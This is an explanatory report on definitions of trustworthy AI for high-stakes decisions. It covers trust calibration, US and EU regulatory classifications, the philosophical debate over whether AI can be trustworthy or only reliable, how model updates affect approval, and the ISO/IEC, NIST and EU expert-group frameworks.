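# What "trustworthy AI" means for high-stakes decisions, and the properties it requires

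## High-stakes decisions, trust and trustworthiness

Governments, standards bodies and research laboratories use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence systems that people can justifiably rely on. Trustworthiness matters most for high-stakes decisions, where an error may kill people or do other grave or irreversible harm. Examples include deciding whether to send an ambulance, whether a skin lesion is cancerous, and whether a tremor came from a nuclear test. Often an AI system supplies a score, a ranking or a summary, and a person then acts on it. The bodies that demand trustworthiness define it differently, though most of their definitions share a few basic notions, and the choice of definition affects what a developer has to prove.

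### Trust and trustworthiness

Everyday speech runs the two words together. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, separate them. For these researchers, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, trust is a characteristic of the user: a willingness to bring a system's results into one's own decisions. Trustworthiness is a characteristic of the system, and describes how it functions in relation to a given task and to what the user needs. Either can exist without the other. A fluent chatbot can win trust that it does not deserve, and a well-tested instrument can sit unused. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trustworthy at all, or only reliable.)

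A language model can be judged trustworthy only for a specific use. It can summarise documents, answer questions and suggest ideas, and it may do one of these well and another badly. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore judge a system against a "target task", the use someone intends for it. A nuclear nonproliferation analyst and a curious student might type the same question into the same model, but they need different things from it, and evidence that satisfies the student may be far from enough for the analyst.

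At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University argued that trust arises in practice and is not an inherent attribute of a technical artifact. Hirsch gave the example of software that scores school essays. When schools introduce it, people discuss its accuracy and precision. Trustworthiness becomes pressing later, when someone contests a grade, and the dispute then also involves the teachers and school boards around the software.

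If trust and trustworthiness can differ, the aim is to make them match. Steinmetz and colleagues adopt the rule that a user should trust a model "as much as it deserves, but not more". Trust that meets this rule is calibrated. For example, an analyst who has found that a language model summarises reports well but sometimes invents references would let it draft the summaries and look up every reference by hand.

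Overtrust means relying on a system more than is warranted. Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google described models that identify serious skin lesions at the National Academies workshop. Developers typically train these models on images of patients who have already had surgery, and the models come to rely heavily on the surgical scars. A doctor overtrusts such a model by accepting its all-clear for a patient who has not yet had surgery, and a good test score makes this mistake easier to make. Steinmetz and colleagues cite earlier research in which users grew complacent when a system's reasoning was obscure or its statistical confidence was high.

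The opposite failure, undertrust, means that people don't use a system that works. A nurse who has seen too many false alarms from older monitors may dismiss an accurate warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, delaying the patient's treatment by hours. Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation described how the team behind SepsisWatch, a sepsis warning tool, worked with front-line staff throughout its development so that they would be willing to use it. Building trust this way is good practice when users trust a system less than it deserves, but it would do harm if they already trusted it too much. In that case, calibration means making users warier.

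People need evidence to judge how much trust a system deserves. Verification checks that developers built the system to its specification, while validation checks that the system does what its real use requires. If the specification called only for a certain accuracy on images from the same clinics, a skin-lesion model could pass verification and still fail validation on patients without scars. Assurance is the wider job of giving whoever accepts the risk justified confidence in the system, by setting out the evidence and the argument that ties it to a stated use. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires designers to present such an argument, called a safety case.

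### Why the stakes raise the bar

A little arithmetic shows how much more a system has to offer when errors are costly. Suppose that a correct output brings a benefit B, that a wrong one does harm H, and that a user who ignores the system neither gains nor loses. If the output is right with probability p, relying on it is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)H

and this is positive only when

p > H / (B + H).

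When harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, so a system that is right more than half the time is worth using. The curious student is roughly in this position. The threshold rises to 90% when the harm is nine times the benefit, and to 99.9% when the harm is 999 times the benefit. In that last case, each use of a system that is right 99% of the time loses, on average, nine times the benefit of a correct answer.

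The threshold depends on the output and the consequences of acting on it, so one system can have several thresholds. Suppose that, for software that sorts emergency calls, missing a real emergency is 99 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Acting on the label "life-threatening" is then justified if the label has more than a 1% chance of being right, while acting on "can wait" requires more than a 99% chance. Steinmetz and colleagues likewise note that in high-consequence settings a user may accept more false alarms to avoid missing a single true case. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so it cannot show whether a system meets either threshold.

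The formula assumes that the user can decline the system's help without losing anything, which is often false. Emergency services, for example, have to prioritize calls. If a person would otherwise do the job, and would be right with probability q at the same stakes, the software is the better choice whenever p is greater than q, however large H is. High stakes alone are therefore no argument against using AI, but they make mistakes about p or q more serious. At H = 999B, each additional tenth of a percentage point of accuracy adds B to the expected value of each use, so a tester who cannot tell 99.8% from 99.9% is missing a difference as large as the entire benefit of a correct answer. A good average is also little reassurance when one error is irreversible, or when nobody will face the decision often enough for the gains to make up for the loss.

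Evidence tends to be thinnest in these cases. In a slide presentation on its trusted-AI work, Sandia says its needs differ from those of industry and academia because its high-consequence applications require well-characterised models, yet many national security problems come with sparse and incomplete data. Solutions have to extrapolate beyond the existing data, sometimes under time pressure and against an adversary. A laboratory can't test a model on thousands of past cases, as a hospital can with a sepsis warning, because it has no comparable archive of the rare events that worry it most.

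### Where institutions draw the line

Gathering evidence takes money and time, so institutions reserve their strictest demands for some uses and need a rule for choosing them. The US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical software, which the agency's Bakul Patel outlined at the National Academies workshop, is a useful starting point because it separates how critical the patient's situation is, from a routine visit to life or death, from how much the software's information counts, from help with managing care up to diagnosis. Institutions broadly agree that the seriousness of the situation matters, but they disagree about how much weight to give the role of the output.

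Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California considers only how severe the consequences of a decision could be. It describes many of its mission-critical applications as "high regret", meaning that faulty decisions can risk human safety or incur significant costs. The description does not list specific uses, set a threshold for "significant", or account for whether a human checks the output.

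The US government's term for AI used in high-stakes decisions is "high-impact AI". The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several protected interests. These include human health and safety, critical infrastructure and public safety, civil rights and privacy, access to things such as housing, credit and employment, access to critical government services, and strategic assets. The category therefore covers much more than decisions that may lead to deaths. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that it merges two categories from the Biden administration's policy, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting"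 AI. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the merged category as a way to track uses that need "heightened due diligence".

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on how to apply it to hiring. The advice, covered in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), shows how much depends on the words "principal basis". The office, which wanted to reassure "overly cautious" agencies, considers that AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's review then justifies the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions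 but objected to this interpretation, arguing that a tool that assesses and recommends job candidates can strongly influence who gets the job without being subject to the required safeguards.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists two ways a system can be classed as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The first is to be a product, or the safety component of a product, that is covered by listed EU product legislation and must undergo an outside conformity assessment. The second is to have a use that appears in Annex III of the Act, an exhaustive list spanning eight areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to the administration of justice.

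For the Annex III route, the European Commission treats the provider's intended purpose for the system as decisive. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it cannot change the system's classification. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify for an exemption, but a provider may claim one if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished.

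The American and European tests therefore leave different gaps. Under M-25-21, an agency can argue that its official, not the software, was the real basis of the decision. The European list rules out most of that argument, but it doesn't cover dangerous uses that were left off it. For instance, the entry on emergency services doesn't cover software that models how a wildfire may spread if the software plays no part in dispatching crews, although a bad forecast could also lead to deaths.

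### A borderline case: ranking emergency calls

Software could listen to emergency calls waiting in a queue, estimate how serious each one is and move the most serious to the top, while a human call-taker answers them and decides what to send. In 2024 the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) ran pilots of AI in emergency call centres, and its *AI special project final report* lists triage to prioritise calls among the uses it considered.

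By LLNL's description the software is plainly high regret, since leaving a heart attack at the bottom of the queue puts human safety at risk. The European Commission reaches the same conclusion on a different basis. Annex III lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and the draft guidelines give almost exactly this example: software that flags waiting calls as life-threatening is high-risk even though the human call-taker still makes the decision. A tool that transcribes a panicked caller and picks out relevant keywords falls outside the class because it does not evaluate the call, while an assistant that listens for keywords to help classify the call's severity falls within it. Yet in a busy control room the two may influence the call-taker in much the same way, since the words "not breathing" highlighted in a transcript work much like an alarm.

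In the United States, M-25-21 applies only to federal agencies, and local governments run most emergency call centres, so the memorandum usually does not apply. It would apply if a federal agency used the software for dispatch in a national park. The agency would have to presume that safety-critical functions of emergency services are high-impact uses, but again only where the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. To avoid the presumption, the agency might use the personnel office's reasoning and point to the call-taker's independent judgement.

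That argument is weak for the order in which calls are answered, because nobody can independently review a call before picking it up, so the ranking is the only basis for that order. The argument is stronger for the later decision about what to send, because by then the call-taker has spoken to the caller. But the research on complacency gives reason to doubt that a hurried person who has just seen a red flag, or no flag, judges the call as they would have without the system. Under the memorandum, a use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight, which leaves room for this doubt.

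### Who writes the definitions, and with what force

The AI Act is law and binds companies as well as public bodies, but it applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte on the Commission's detailed draft guidelines, points out that the guidelines will remain non-binding even in final form, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act bindingly.

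M-25-21 is an instruction from the president's budget office to the rest of the executive branch, and it affects private vendors only through what agencies require of them. Standards such as UL 4600 are voluntary until a regulator or a contract makes them mandatory. LLNL's "high regret" is the laboratory's own description of its work and does not bind anyone outside it. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, which probably excludes much of the weapons laboratories' most serious work. For that work, the laboratories' own definitions matter more than their lack of legal force would suggest.

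## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy or only reliable

Many philosophers would use the word "reliance" for what Steinmetz and colleagues call trust. These philosophers point out that people rely on lifts and alarm clocks without trusting them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems can be honest, treats it as widely accepted that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. If only people can supply that factor, AI cannot be trustworthy in the strict sense, and a regulator who demands trustworthy AI can at most get reliable AI from people who are accountable for it.

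Definitions of trustworthy AI differ in how much they require beyond reliability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns military AI, follows the psychologists Malle and Ullman in distinguishing performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Steinmetz and colleagues' definition focuses mainly on performance, while the European Commission's expert group wants trustworthy AI to be lawful and ethical as well as robust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* advises against rating systems on a single scale of trustworthiness, because a weapon's ability to acquire targets may reveal nothing about its moral characteristics.

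### The case for "reliable" only

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will, whereas reliance may depend on their habits, fear or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. Similarly, after a poisoning scare, shoppers may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep the food safe, whether or not they also trust the shopkeeper to care about them.

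Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turned this distinction into an argument against the phrase "trustworthy AI". In outline:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them in a way that they could betray, because one counts on their good will or holds them responsible for what they do.
2. An AI system has no good will and cannot bear responsibility.
3. Only something that people can trust, and not merely rely on, can be trustworthy.
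4. An AI system can therefore be reliable, but not trustworthy.

Ryan reaches the opening premise by comparing three accounts of trust. All of them require confidence in the other party, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does. Trust in an AI system can meet these conditions, for example when someone rides in a self-driving car. The "rational" account requires nothing more and treats trust as a prediction. The "affective" account adds that the trusted party acts out of good will. The "normative" account instead adds that it acts because it ought to, and deserves blame if it doesn't. Ryan thinks the rational account describes only reliance, and gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well purely because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but they would be unwise to trust him.

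The premise about AI systems is that they can neither be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them nor take the blame when something goes wrong. Ryan argues that a program may imitate an emotional reaction, but nothing matters to it. If a fault in a car's decision-making causes a crash, the manufacturer should not escape responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy. Ryan also discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's imagined case of a robot chauffeur that will not run a red light on the way to hospital. Its owner may feel let down, but even Tavani considers it unfair to say that the robot betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice.

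Ryan limits the argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and today's language models handle a far wider range. The argument still largely applies to them because it depends on feeling and responsibility, and a system doesn't acquire either just by taking on more tasks.

### Replies to the sceptics

Some philosophers deny that trust requires good will. Katherine Hawley held that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Ferrario (2026) applies her idea to AI in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. On this view, a system deserves trust if it upholds the commitments that go with its intended use, and these need not be moral ones. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp similarly derive an AI system's obligations from its function. *Honesty and Its Limits* allows that, if Simion and Kelp are right, even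 systems deliberately built without agency could count as honest or dishonest.

These functional accounts explain how a machine can meet a standard. They explain less well why anyone is wronged when it fails, because a commitment normally needs someone to make it. For example, any promises about a fracture detector's performance would come from its manufacturer, not from the detector itself.

People making high-stakes decisions probably should not want the richer kind of trust either. Ryan, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, notes that people sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, so trust can go beyond what the record supports. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) quotes a more demanding view from Lars Hertzberg, that trusting a person leaves no room for distrusting them in certain respects. An analyst who uses a language model's summaries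 but checks its references is right to trust it in one respect and not another, which Hertzberg's view rules out. In Hertzberg's terms, this calibrated trust is reliance, so an engineer would lose very little by conceding the word "trust" to the sceptics.

Another reply starts from how users behave. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) accepts that AI has no real intent, but considers "reliance" the wrong word for users' attitude because people attribute intent to AI anyway. Ryan responds to a similar proposal, that people may have "quasi-trust" in machines that seem like social beings, by arguing that such trust is misplaced. This seems correct as far as it goes, because a user's sense of betrayal is a fact about the user, not the machine. The more useful part of Jacovi et al.'s paper is its definition of trustworthiness, which they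 explicitly separate from the one used in sociology.

They define a model as trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of maintaining C. The contract can be any behaviour the user expects in a given context, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A person trusts the model to maintain C if they perceive it as trustworthy to C and accept vulnerability to its actions. Trust requires a perceived risk, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust.

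Jacovi and Miller call trust in a model "warranted" if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust a model, changing how well it works, for instance by handicapping it, and then measuring their trust again. If people trust the handicapped model just as much, something else caused their trust, perhaps a polished interface. Jacovi and Miller cite an earlier study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

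The contract also makes "trust that the model is correct" more precise. A model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task may still be worth consulting if its users know which kinds of case it usually gets right. They cannot learn this from an overall score.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses this definition and concedes that critics could fairly call it over-simplified. The definition leaves out good will, so a sceptic could accept it and read "trustworthy to C" as "reliable for C".

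*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention in automated decision-makers, for working out responsibility after a system has caused unintended harm. Such measures could help an investigator, but they would not enable the machine to answer for the harm, which Ryan's normative account requires.

Others accept the sceptical conclusion and reserve "trustworthy" for people and institutions. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and ask whether the organisations using it are trustworthy. For example, eBay's users rely on its software but trust the company. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) warns that calling artefacts trustworthy can obscure the moral responsibility of the people and institutions involved, and adds that many people subject to AI systems have little choice or recourse. A caller waiting in an emergency queue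 is in this position.

Jacovi and Miller also recognise trust in a developer, but they treat it as trust between people "by proxy" and exclude it from their definition. This separation is useful in practice because a conscientious company can release an inaccurate model, while fear of lawsuits can lead a cynical company to release an accurate one. Evidence about the company therefore cannot replace testing the model, and a good test result does not show who will put things right after a failure.

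### What an approval covers after an update

Developers keep changing their systems, but both sides have assumed that there is one definite system to judge. Ferrario asks when an updated system is still the one that passed its assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" turns a high-risk system into a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

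Ferrario imagines a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians believe it needs a full reassessment.

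To settle such disputes, Ferrario uses a criterion from an earlier paper. According to Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a system x is the same at times t₁ and t₂ if and only if it has the same technical function at both, the same set of commitments (its "trustworthiness profile"), and the same overall level of trustworthiness:

τₓ(t₁) = τₓ(t₂).

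In a toy example, the only commitment is to keep accuracy above 90%. The level τ is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 below that. In the emergency case, the fairness constraints and new explanations change the set of commitments, so the original system no longer exists unless the provider had planned for those changes.

Suppose that a hospital approves a model for detecting fractures in X-rays, subject to the toy commitment, and that the developer retrains it every month. In January it is 94% accurate. In February it is 92% accurate, so τ is still 1 and it counts as the same system, however much its internal workings have changed. In March a poor batch of data lowers accuracy to 88%, τ falls to 0.5, and the approved system no longer exists. In April accuracy is back at 93%. The formula compares only the two dates, so by that test April's model is the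 same system as January's. But Ferrario also compares retraining after such a fall to reassembling a watch from its parts, which in his view produces a different watch. The difference matters to an assessor because April's model needs a new approval only if it is a different system.

The criterion can also be too strict. It requires the levels to be equal, so a model that improves from 0.5 to 1 no longer counts as the same model, just as if it had declined.

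A more serious problem for patients is that two equally accurate versions of a model can make different errors. Two versions that are each 94% accurate make 60 mistakes in 1,000 X-rays. If none of the mistakes coincide, the versions give different results for 120 patients. A radiologist who had learned where January's model tends to fail would then check the wrong images in February, even though the developer had kept its accuracy commitment. The radiologist would no longer know where the model tends to fail, which Jacovi and Miller consider essential to trust in a model's correctness. A commitment for high-stakes use should therefore cover which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many.

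If the hospital approved monthly retraining in advance, what it found trustworthy in January is best described as a model together with a procedure for changing it. The evidence would then have to cover where new data comes from, which tests each version must pass, and what result would make the hospital return to the previous version. However, Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change. Approval at one hospital also may not carry over to another. In the 2025 paper, two hospitals buy copies of the same fracture detector, and the copies diverge because one hospital retrains its copy carefully and the other doesn't.

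Ferrario recommends monitoring a single composite level, because an alarm for every small change in every property would overwhelm regulators. This would allow one property to fall temporarily if the others stay high. But if a fracture detector begins to miss broken necks, better explanations would do little to make up for it, so high-stakes uses need separate minimum levels for the properties on which lives depend.

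### How researchers use the word

Philosophers have been careful about the word "trustworthy", but its usage still varies. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. Of the 241 papers that contained the word "trustworthiness", the review set aside six extended abstracts, screened the other 235 and analysed the 43 that engaged substantively with the concept.

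The reviewers sorted the ways in which these papers understand trustworthiness into seven themes:

- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- users' tendency to see AI as human
- ethics, including fairness
- wider effects on society
- justified reliance on a technically robust system
- definitions taken from standards bodies or from established models of trust

The reviewers also counted how many of the 43 papers mention properties from an international standard on trustworthiness. Transparency appears in 21, accountability and explainability in 12 each, robustness in four, and safety and reliability in three each. Reliability, which the sceptics would put in place of trustworthiness, is thus among the least mentioned. Twelve of the papers examine the trustworthiness of the institutions that develop AI, so the view that the word belongs to organisations has some support in practice.

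Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers often confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some papers measure the user's attitude, through questionnaires or by recording how often people follow a system's advice, while others report technical scores. Of the 43 papers reviewed, 34 had no explicit verification or validation, and five of the other nine used surveys for it. High-stakes fields such as healthcare, finance and law account for 22 of the 43, so at least 13 papers in those fields had no explicit checks.

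These counts describe one research community. A search for "trustworthiness" at two ethics conferences will miss papers by engineers who use the word "reliability" instead, which probably partly explains the low figure for that property.

### Whether a definition must name someone

The dispute makes little difference to how anyone should test a model. Ryan and Jacovi would both want to know how often the fracture detector is right and on which patients. The dispute matters more to anyone defining "trustworthy AI", who has to decide whether a system can be trustworthy based on its properties alone.

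An AI system can be trustworthy under the contract definition, although Jacovi and Miller chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Ryan holds that a list of system properties defines reliability at most, and that trustworthiness requires people who accept responsibility for the result. The emergency triage case shows the practical difference. After the hospital's engineers altered the provider's system, it might still have passed every performance test and so met a definition based on properties, even if the provider and the hospital each held the other responsible for the changes.

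High-stakes decisions are a strong reason to require a named person or organisation to be responsible for an AI system, whether the system can be trustworthy or only reliable. If a fracture detector is updated every month, someone must have the authority to withdraw the March version, and a patient whose fracture it missed needs to know who owes them an explanation. The named person or organisation therefore has to be responsible for each update as well as the original release.

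## How standards bodies and the EU define trustworthy AI

Official definitions mostly leave aside the dispute over whether a machine can be trustworthy. They apply the word to systems and list the properties a system needs to qualify. Three such definitions come from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an expert group that advised the European Commission. They overlap a good deal but differ on fairness and human oversight, and none sets a threshold for calling a system trustworthy.

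### ISO and IEC: meeting expectations verifiably

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary (TS 5723), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The wording is so general partly because the vocabulary applies wherever people use information technology. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), the definition dates from 2019, when an advisory group surveyed existing standards work and identified the common elements.

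ISO and IEC use the same definition in two AI documents, TR 24028 (an overview of trustworthiness in AI) and ISO/IEC 22989 (AI terminology). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working page for comparing the AI committee's standards, reproduces the definition from both. TR 24028 defines trust separately, as a person's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended.

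The four notes to the definition in TS 5723 explain that different characteristics apply in different contexts, and that those which apply need verification. They give fifteen examples: accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and usability. The AI terminology standard gives only twelve, leaving out accuracy, controllability and robustness. Both lists begin with "for instance", so a developer can't derive a complete set of tests from either.

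According to another note, organisations can be trustworthy as well as products and data, so someone who agrees with Ryan that only people and institutions should be called trustworthy could still use the definition. The last note includes measurability and "demonstrability by means of objective evidence" under verifiability.

The definition resembles Jacovi and Miller's idea of a contract, since both make trustworthiness depend on what people expect of a system. But neither the definition nor its notes rank the stakeholders or require their expectations to be reasonable, which is a problem when expectations are too low, mistaken or in conflict.

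Suppose a rural hospital with no radiologist on duty at night expects a fracture detector to find seven fractures in ten, and tests confirm that it finds eight. The detector counts as trustworthy because it has verifiably exceeded the hospital's expectations, even though it misses one fracture in five. It would earn that label mostly because the hospital expected so little, though it may well be worth using if the alternative is a tired junior doctor who finds six.

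Mistaken expectations can make a good system look bad. If nurses believe that a sepsis tool should never raise a false alarm, a tool that saves many lives will still fail to meet their expectations. Explaining what the tool can do would correct those expectations and help calibrate the nurses' trust. But the maker of a poor product could also use a leaflet to warn users of frequent misses, lowering their expectations until the product met them without any change to the software.

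Conflicts are common where protecting one group burdens another. Suppose an emergency centre receives 1,000 calls, of which 20 are life-threatening. On a cautious setting, the software that ranks calls flags 150 of them and catches all 20 emergencies. On a selective setting, it flags only 30 of those 150 and catches 17. Callers expect the software to catch every emergency, which only the cautious setting does. But 130 of that setting's 150 flags are false, and call-takers expect to be able to rely on a flag.

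The harm from each kind of error is a better basis for choosing a setting than users' expectations. The cautious setting adds 120 flags, three of which are emergencies, so each extra flag has a 2.5% chance of being right. If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, a flag is worth acting on when that chance is above 1%, so the cautious setting is the right one. High-stakes uses therefore need a minimum standard that doesn't depend on what users expect.

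The requirement of verifiability offers users more protection. Imagine software that has distinguished earthquakes from nuclear tests without error for ten years, while its owner has kept it and its records secret. Nobody outside can demonstrate its accuracy with objective evidence, so for outsiders it doesn't meet the definition. This is odd if trustworthiness is a property of the system, because publishing the records would make the software trustworthy without changing it. It would be clearer to say that the software may deserve reliance but outsiders can't know whether it does. In practice the result is the same, since an analyst who can't see the evidence has no good grounds for acting on the output.

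The definition does not require anyone to understand how the software works. If the owner released the records but kept the code secret, outsiders could still measure how often the software had been right. They would find it harder to judge how it would handle a kind of explosion that had not occurred in those ten years.

Testers also cannot check an expectation directly. A note in ISO/IEC 22989 says that verification assures only that a product conforms to its specification. If "verifiable" has the same sense in the definition of trustworthiness, someone must first turn each expectation into a requirement. If that requirement is badly chosen, the skin-lesion model that relies on surgical scars would pass.

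The ISO and IEC documents are also not fully consistent. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance "under any circumstances", which no real system can do, whereas TS 5723 requires this only "under a variety of circumstances", which almost any system can do. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that a fuller standard on the concepts of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC 31303, had reached the ballot on its draft by October 2026. A new subgroup is looking for gaps between different projects' vocabularies.

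### NIST: seven characteristics

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. A chapter of it, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
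- protection of privacy
- fairness, including the management of harmful bias

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and shows it as the base for the other characteristics. A fracture detector is valid if evidence shows that it finds fractures in the patients a hospital actually treats. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

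NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and a system that detects fractures in X-rays shows why. Encrypting patients' records does not help a patient whose fracture the system misses, and a clear explanation of the error helps only if a doctor notices the error in time. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, though, since NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable. Reliability also depends partly on security, because an attacker who can alter the X-rays can make a valid detector useless.

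NIST advises people measuring accuracy to use realistic data that represents the expected conditions of use and to document their methods. They should also consider false positives and false negatives, how people and the system work together, and whether results hold beyond the training conditions. A developer who followed this advice would have tested the skin-lesion model on patients without surgical scars.

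#### What counts as safe

NIST takes its definition of "safe" from TS 5723. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Read literally, this is very strict within the defined conditions and requires nothing outside them. Emergency-call software that puts one heart-attack call in a thousand at the back of the queue is unsafe, even if human call-takers made the same mistake five times as often. A self-driving car whose defined conditions were dry roads in daylight could meet the definition and still be lethal in fog. Developers have an incentive to define the conditions narrowly, so an assessor should compare them with the conditions in which people will use the system.

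TR 24028 instead defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". By this definition, the call-ranking software could be safe if someone had judged one error in a thousand tolerable. This definition suits high-stakes decisions better because every option usually carries some risk, including not using AI. But somebody must decide what is tolerable, and the callers who bear the risk may have no say.

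NIST does not resolve this, but it says risks of serious injury or death should receive the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management. It suggests measures such as simulation, testing in the setting of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down or have a person intervene.

#### Trade-offs and the weakest characteristic

NIST expects the characteristics to conflict. Making a system easier to interpret may expose private information or reduce accuracy, and protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data is scarce. Suppose a hospital has only 40 X-rays of a rare spinal fracture, and removing details that might identify the patients lowers a detector's success rate on that fracture from 96% to 92%. The detector would miss 40 more of the next 1,000 patients with the fracture. NIST says analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot settle it, because the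 answer depends on the values at stake. The organisation should be open about its choice and able to justify it.

NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It gives no formula, but one way to read the remark is to score each relevant characteristic from 0 to 1 and take the lowest score as the result:

T = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

A detector that scored 0.9 on six characteristics and 0.2 on "valid and reliable" would get 0.2 overall under a rule that takes the lowest score, but 0.8 under one that averages them. Ferrario's composite level is more like the average because it lets strong properties make up for a weak one.

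Rating a system by its lowest-scoring characteristic is safer when lives are at stake, but it can be unreasonable. An airbag controller that nobody can interpret would score badly overall, however well it worked. NIST avoids this by accepting that the characteristics rarely all apply and that some matter less in a given setting. But this gives whoever decides which ones apply a great deal of influence over the rating.

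The framework leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgement. NIST took a similar approach in its draft TEVV-Athlon Framework, published in August 2026 (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method that organisations use to build their own assessments instead of one-size-fits-all tests. This flexibility makes sense in a guide for every sector, but two hospitals could both follow NIST's advice and accept very different rates of missed fractures.

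#### The revision

NIST is revising the framework but still publishes the 2023 text. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to instruct NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not single out the fairness characteristic, but NIST's discussion of fairness refers to equality, equity and discrimination, so that passage may well change.

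NIST has also adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI), which an executive order introduced on 29 September 2026. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* now describes the programme's mission as strengthening trust in super intelligence. The new name covers the programme's ordinary work on testing and standards, so "trustworthy SI" in a NIST document does not necessarily refer to a more powerful kind of system.

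### The EU expert group: lawful, ethical and robust

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, quote the group's three conditions. A trustworthy system is lawful, is ethical, and is robust in both a technical and a social sense, since even well-intended systems can cause harm. The group then names seven requirements:

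- oversight by people, who stay free to decide for themselves
- safety and technical robustness
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- transparency
- fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination
- the good of society and the environment
- accountability

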